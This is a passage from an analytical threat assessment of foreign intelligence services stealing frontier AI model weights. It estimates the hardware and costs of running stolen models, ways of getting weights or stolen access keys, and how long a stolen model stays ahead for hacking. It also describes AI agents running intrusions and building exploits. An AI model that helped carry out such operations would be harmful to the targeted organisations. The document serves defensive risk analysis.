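For Kimi K3 this comes to 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 accelerator (a chip built for AI work) has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take up the memory of ten.

In practice, ten are not enough. In July 2026 a user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that they had run it on 16 H200s in two linked machines. The files took up 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. Each chip held about 103 gigabytes of weights and had only 8 gigabytes left for the text the model was working on, which gave the whole system room for about 309,000 tokens. If an AI agent in the middle of an intrusion has to keep 100,000 tokens in memory, the two machines could run three agents at once.

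Memory is a bigger problem than calculation. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters, under 4 per cent, for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but the chips have to hold all of them because the next token may need different ones.

A closed model could be larger or use more bits per parameter. The figures below are for weights alone.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | H200s needed |
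|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 TB | 20 |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | 40 |
| 10 trillion (invented) | 4 | 5 TB | 36 |
| 10 trillion (invented) | 16 | 20 TB | 142 |

A thief who was short of chips could compress a 16-bit model to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to run at 4 bits from the start, so its users avoid that loss.

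At an assumed $40,000 per chip, 16 H200s would cost $640,000 and 142 would cost about $5.7 million, not counting the machines that hold them or the network that connects them. The smaller sum is about what RAND's analyst would pay for one way into Chrome. Export rules make the chips hard for Iran, Russia and North Korea to buy openly, but a government that needs 16 only has to smuggle in two machines. It could instead rent chips abroad through a front company, though the owner of the machines might discover the stolen model or copy it.

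Sixteen chips could run a few operations but not hundreds. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 of them for serving Kimi K3 to customers. An intelligence service would have far fewer users, but it would need more than sixteen chips to attack many organisations at once.

### Running costs and engineers

Each attempt costs little. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks at developers' advertised prices.

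| Model | Cost per run | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $85,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $1,190 |

A thief would pay for chips, electricity and staff instead of a price per token, and would lack a large company's economies of scale. Even if that made each run ten times as expensive, a thousand runs with a model like Opus would cost $850,000, which any of these states could afford.

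Speed could be a bigger limit. On the 16 H200s, Kimi K3 wrote about 17 tokens a second for a single user, and 147 a second in total for 54 users with short requests. If the model writes a tenth of the tokens in a 100-million-token run and reads the rest, the writing alone would take one agent about a week. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 Nvidia chips, which would cut the writing time to about a day. Most official instructions for Kimi K3 assume newer chips than the H200, so a country that can smuggle in only older ones would have a slower attacker.

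The service would also need a kind of engineer that hacking units don't usually employ. The user who ran Kimi K3 on H200s first tried vLLM, a free program for running large models. A bug made it load 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip instead of about 98, and doubling the number of chips hardly reduced the figure. The user switched to SGLang, another free program, and had to fix two more faults before the model worked. vLLM's official setup guide, *Kimi K3*, also lists InfiniBand, a fast type of network, as a requirement for linking several machines.

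That model was popular, it had public instructions, and its developer wants people to run it. A stolen closed model would come with no instructions, and free software might not support its architecture. The thieves would also have to steal the developer's software or write a replacement. A handful of good engineers could probably do this in weeks or months, and Iran and North Korea both train capable programmers. But the delay would reduce the value of the theft, because open-weight models would keep improving.

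The third premise therefore holds, at least on a small scale, for most states that run real hacking operations. It is less certain for a very large model or for a service that would have to hire its first AI engineers after the theft.

### What free models already do

Second-tier services can avoid much of this trouble by using a smaller open-weight model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". He noted that the hacker in the OALABS case had used models from late 2025, and thought the hacker could have automated as much with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. OALABS Research thought someone could probably repeat the work with models such as Kimi. The South Korean bank breaches that autumn, in which the attacker relied heavily on a cheap DeepSeek model, suggest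 both were right.

Uren conceded that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign and that expert users were the ones benefiting from them. This left a gap between what the models offered and what services without experts needed. GLM-5.3 and Artex have since filled part of it.

Hackers seem to prefer closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a study by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, in which hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models. They might find open-weight models inadequate, but Talos studied logs left behind by programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so it would mainly have found people who use closed models. The study is better evidence that hackers can already get commercial access, which should be part of the baseline for judging what a stolen model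 would add.

The main objection to Uren's argument is that a stolen model would be most useful for work that isn't ordinary. So far, only closed models are known to have taken over AISI's hardened network.

The lead in exploit development may also matter more to a weak service than to a strong one, because a weak service has nobody to finish the exploits a model leaves incomplete. The leading US models finished nearly three times as many V8 exploits as GLM-5.3, but their average score, which gives credit for partial work, was only about one and a half times as high. A second-tier service would get the nearly threefold advantage, while an elite unit, which can finish partial work itself, would get an advantage closer to one and a half times. This is the best reason to think that a second-tier service would gain more from a stolen model, even now that good open-weight models are free.

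The gain matters only if the service attacks targets that need such exploits. A service that wants money, or information about dissidents and regional rivals, can usually find a victim with an unpatched server or a reused password. At AISI's prices, one run with Opus costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did much worse than Opus on the simulated network, but a service that doesn't care which of a thousand poorly defended companies it enters might still prefer 71 attempts.

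A second-tier service might become more ambitious once it had a better model. Iran, for example, might try to break into a well-defended Israeli network that it had thought out of reach. No public case shows a weak service doing this with AI. The service would also still need people who could interpret what it found and keep the access secret.

### Getting the weights

The services with the most to gain are also the least able to steal a model. An elite unit might get past the leading developers' defences, but a second-tier service that could regularly do so would not be second-tier for long. The value of trying is

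expected gain = chance of getting the weights × uplift

If an elite unit had a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model and a second-tier service had a 2 per cent chance, the second-tier service would need to gain 15 times as much from the model for its attempt to be worth as much. These percentages are invented to illustrate a real gap in ability between the two kinds of service.

One criminal case in Anthropic's report gives an idea of how a weaker attacker might fare. A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, and all failed. But it did steal working access keys for several developers' models from an AI supplier.

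Access is much easier to steal than weights. Contractors used a key to access Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A stolen key is also more convenient for a service with few chips or engineers, because the developer runs the model. The key stops working once someone notices the theft, but the service can buy another. Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen keys and accounts, and a hacktivist who worked with them for a month.

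AI might help weak services steal weights. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported a break-in in September that was part of a bug-hunting programme. However, breaking into a product is still far from copying the model behind it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers it very unlikely that AI would help low-skilled attackers enough for them to steal weights, and says he would worry more about capable states in any case.

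North Korea is the most plausible exception, since it is already good at placing its people in foreign companies under false names. An insider can get past some defences that would stop an outside hacker. But few employees have access to the weights, and it is hard to move more than a terabyte out of a company unnoticed. An infiltrator would probably need months to get a job with that access, if they ever did.

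### Copies from other states

A weak service could also get the model from a stronger one. Russia, for example, might steal a model and pass it to Iran or North Korea, which have both supplied Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. There is no public evidence that any state has shared stolen weights, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reasons not to share it.

A state that shared a stolen model could never take the copy back. The recipient might lose it, use it so carelessly that the developer discovered the theft, or even use it against the state that shared it. In 2023 the security firm SentinelOne reported that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker.

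A cautious ally could keep the weights and share what the model produces. It might hand over a finished exploit for a target both countries want to hack, or let the weaker service send requests to a model running on the ally's servers. The weaker service would then need no accelerators or AI engineers. But the ally could see the weaker service's targets, which few intelligence services would like, and could end the arrangement at any time.

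A state could also resell stolen weights. Banerjee's rough guess is that another country might pay more than $100 million for them, though he doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would want to buy them. For North Korea, $100 million would be an eighth to a quarter of what it allegedly spends on hacking in a year. It could also buy five ready-to-use phone exploits at the highest price Operation Zero has advertised.

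To know what it was getting, a buyer would also have to run the model before paying, and a seller who allowed that might never be paid. The seller could later sell the same file to others. These problems favour a deal between governments that already trade in weapons over a sale by criminals.

Weaker services have gained an elite unit's tools through leaks before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools apparently taken from the NSA. About a month later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used one of them to spread to computers in around 150 countries. The attackers had not needed the skill to build the exploit or steal it. If an elite unit stole a frontier model, the weights could also leak from that unit's network, which might be less secure than the developer's.

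Someone might also publish stolen weights on purpose. Banerjee thinks that hacktivists who believe in open AI might do this but that a state probably wouldn't, because the developer could recognise its own model and the diplomatic damage would be serious. Meta's LLaMA spread across the internet within about a week of its limited release in 2023. If a current frontier model leaked in the same way, every second-tier service could get it without stealing anything. Companies beyond the reach of American courts might soon rent out access to it, and then those services wouldn't need their own chips either.

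## How long the advantage lasts and how large it could be

A stolen model becomes less useful every month because free models catch up with it, its developer builds better versions, and defenders fix the flaws it would have found. A weak service that gets stolen weights from an ally or a leak gets them late, so it gains less from them.

### Why a stolen model loses value

The thief's lead over free models ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Published estimates of the lag suggest this happens four to seven months after the closed model comes out, so the thief has those months to use the copy. AISI describes the same gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before everyone else can download something similar.

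The thief also has only the version that was stolen. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later received a newer version of the same model. AISI reported that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the earlier one. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version had never finished it. Someone who had copied the earlier version would have missed both improvements.

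A stolen model can fall much further short if it is a whole generation behind. A copy of Opus 4.6 would have had almost none of the skill at building exploits that Carlini and colleagues found in Mythos Preview, and a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would have lacked GPT-6 Astra's ability to take over Zero Energy.

When the developer builds a better model, the stolen one at first adds as much as before, because the thief's alternatives have not changed. The stolen model adds less once defenders start using the new model or Chinese companies distil it into the free models that the thief could have downloaded anyway.

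A state that still had access to the developer's network could steal the next version too. It would already have the chips and most of the software, so it could set up the second copy more quickly than the first. Its lead might then last as long as its access did.

### How fast hacking skill is growing

The lag determines how long a stolen model stays ahead, and faster progress makes its lead larger during that time. AISI measures the speed of progress with time horizons. It rates each hacking task by how long a human expert would need, then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

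In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy to measure the two models well. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt.

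Two other groups have produced similar figures. The research firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The non-profit METR measures software engineering, a broader skill, and AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's results.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
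|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

These estimates are based on few models and few long tasks. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Still, leaving out any single model moved its February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger risk is that the trend changes. AISI admitted in December that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In the same week, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

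A doubling time makes it possible to estimate how a lead shrinks. If free models follow the same trend as closed ones, the stolen model can handle tasks longer than theirs by a factor of

2^(months of lead left ÷ doubling time)

For a model stolen with a six-month lead, this gives:

| Months since the theft | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
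| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | Equal | Equal |

Faster progress gives the thief a bigger lead at the start but doesn't make it last longer. At the faster rate, a thief who needs two months to get the model running loses more than 40% of the advantage before the first operation. In practice, the lead would shrink in steps, because free models improve only when someone releases a new one. The release of GLM-5.3 nearly halved the gap in exploit building in a single day.

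### What defenders have found and fixed

A stolen model loses value as free models give the thief an alternative and as defenders fix the flaws it could help exploit. Project Glasswing, the largest known effort to fix such flaws, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it gave a wider group of vetted security teams access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

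Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic itself found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical so far, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

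The public can't see how many flaws in the partners' products remain unpatched. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Some partners seem to work quickly. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws it credited to Mythos Preview within weeks, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

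Open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models find there. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

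Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which relayed the figures to a security mailing list. Patching sped up, but so many more flaws were reported that the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

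Some of those reported flaws aren't real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. The maintainer of curl, the data-transfer program, received 45 reports and had reviewed 34 by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. For both reasons, maintainers have probably fixed more than 12 per cent of the real flaws, though nobody knows how much more.

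*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck counted entries in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which seems to be incomplete. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the dashboard's own total at 421 in early September, so that total rose by about 200 in the two months when VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes. By either count, most reported flaws are still open.

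A thief's exploit stops working when someone else finds and fixes the flaw it uses. Garrity's September review lists 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them. This is better evidence of rediscovery than the more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates, which VulnCheck also took as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings.

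How quickly flaws are patched depends heavily on who maintains the software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Companies that used Anthropic's scanning product, with a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. A thief's exploit for a volunteer-run program is therefore likely to keep working longer than one for Firefox.

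A patch also protects only the people who install it. The ratings firm Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

GLM-5.3 could find many of the flaws in the backlog, and any flaw that a free model can find and exploit adds nothing to the value of a theft. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. That suggests most of them are of little interest to ordinary criminals, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which try to keep their exploits out of such counts.

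Defenders with the same model would not find everything the thief finds. In the web-program test that GLM-5.3 led, one of its runs found only about two thirds of the flaws that the other found. If a defender and a thief each ran the same model once on that program, the defender would miss about a third of the flaws the thief found.

### What outlasts the lead

Some of what a state gains in those few months stays useful after free models have caught up. For example, a hacking unit can build more exploits than it needs while the stolen model is ahead and save the rest for later. Even if defenders using AI have cut the average life of a zero-day exploit from the 6.9 years RAND estimated to one or two, that is still much longer than the lead.

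Hidden access can last even longer, as Volt Typhoon's did, because fixing the flaw that let an intruder in does not remove the intruder. If a unit used a stolen model to enter ten extra networks in four months and stayed in each for two years, it would get 20 years of access in total, nearly all of it after the model had lost its lead.

A state could also train its domestic models on the stolen model's answers. American companies try to block the accounts used in the distillation campaigns that The Next Web describes, but no developer could do that to a state running its own copy of the model.

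A state that expected its advantage from a stolen model to last only months would have good reason to use the model quickly. It could use the model mainly for breaking in and building exploits, and leave reading and translating to free models, which do that work nearly as well. Defenders might then see a burst of intrusions soon after the theft, or discover them years later if the state was careful.

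### A worked estimate

The useful window, W, is the time during which the stolen model is both working and ahead:

W = lead at theft − time to put the model to work

The numbers in this example are invented. If the stolen model is six months ahead of everything else the state can use, and engineers need two months to get it running, the advantage lasts W = 6 − 2 = 4 months.

The gain in each of those months depends on how many exploits the unit can produce and how many its operators can use. The second number is the unit's capacity. Exploits beyond it bring no extra operations, so

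monthly gain = min(capacity, output with the model) − min(capacity, output without it)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers.

| Invented example | Output without the model | Output with it | Capacity | Monthly gain | Gain over 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite unit | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 |
| Second-tier service | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 12 |

The elite unit doubles its output but can use only half of the increase. It still gains more than three times as many exploits as the second-tier service, although the second-tier service's gain is proportionally larger.

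Finally, the total has to be multiplied by the share of exploits that survive patching long enough for the unit to use them.

| Change to the example | Elite unit | Second-tier service |
|---|---|---|
| Every exploit survives | 40 | 12 |
| Half survive | 20 | 6 |
| Half survive, and the elite unit's capacity is 20 instead of 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Half survive, capacity is 30 again, and the model is an unreleased one with three more months of lead | 35 | 10.5 |

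Assuming that only half the exploits will still work is fairly pessimistic for the attacker. If exploits stop working at a steady rate and the unit wants to use them a year later, this assumption implies that they last about 17 months on average. With RAND's average of 6.9 years, about 87 per cent would still work after a year.

The three extra months for an unreleased model are a reasonable guess. According to an earlier version of the dashboard from Anthropic (2026), the company began using a snapshot of Mythos Preview in February 2026, so the model existed at least five to nine weeks before it was announced. Anthropic was using the snapshot to look for flaws in open-source software, so someone who stole an unreleased model might still find that its developer had already started fixing the flaws it could find.

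The example overstates the thief's gain in one way, because it assumes that free models don't improve for four months and then catch up all at once. If they improve steadily instead, the elite unit's output without the stolen model might climb from 20 to 40 over the window. After two months it would reach 30, which is all the operators can use, and the stolen model would add nothing from then on. The elite unit's gain would fall from 40 to 10, before any patching, and the second-tier service's from 12 to 3.6. A free model can therefore make the stolen one useless without equalling it, as long as it keeps the operators fully occupied.

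### What decides which service gains more

A longer window or better survival doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for both services, because it raises both totals by the same proportion. A change in the elite unit's capacity can reverse the ranking by itself. The unit gains 10 exploits a month if its operators can use 30, but none if they can use only 20. The two services tie when the elite unit's operators can use 23, where each service gains three a month, so a cut of less than a quarter from 30 is enough to reverse the ranking.

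A shorter window can also let the second-tier service gain more than the elite one, if the two have different alternatives to the stolen model. A Chinese elite unit might have early access to domestic models only three months behind the stolen one. After two months of setup, it would have a one-month window and gain 10 exploits, compared with the second-tier service's 12. A Russian elite unit that depends on free models would have the full four months.

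Survival rates would have to differ even more. An elite unit attacks organisations that patch quickly, while a second-tier service can pick victims that don't. If a quarter of the elite unit's exploits survived and all of the second-tier service's did, the totals would again be 10 and 12.

| Input | Enough to put the second-tier service ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elite unit's capacity | A fall from 30 to below 23 | Accounts of how states approve and staff operations. No service publishes its backlog. |
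| Elite unit's lead at theft | A fall from 6 months to about 3 | Measured lags for free models, but almost nothing about private Chinese ones |
| Elite unit's time to start | A rise from 2 months to about 5 | Users' reports of setting up large open-weight models |
| Elite unit's survival share | Less than a third of the other service's | Patch counts for open-source software, and old data on how long exploits last |
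| Elite unit's output with the model | A fall from 40 to below 23 | Public tests of exploit development |

The best evidence is about output and lead, which researchers can test in a laboratory. Outsiders know least about capacity, the input that would need to change least to reverse the ranking. Joyce's remark that states seldom need zero-days suggests that some elite units already have as many exploits as they can use, but the NSA's interest in using Mythos for offensive operations suggests that at least one agency expects to use more.

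These numbers are invented, and twenty exploits a month is far too many for one unit if every exploit is a zero-day, since Google counted 75 zero-days for all attackers in 2024. But dividing all the outputs and capacities by ten would shrink both totals without changing the ranking.

Capacity can also change. Suppose that free models, by translating and sorting stolen files, raise the elite unit's capacity from 20 exploits a month to 24, while it still builds only 20. A stolen model would let the unit build the other four, a gain of 16 over four months, compared with 12 for the second-tier service. Free AI that helps analysts could therefore make it more worthwhile for an elite unit to steal a model that is better at writing exploits.
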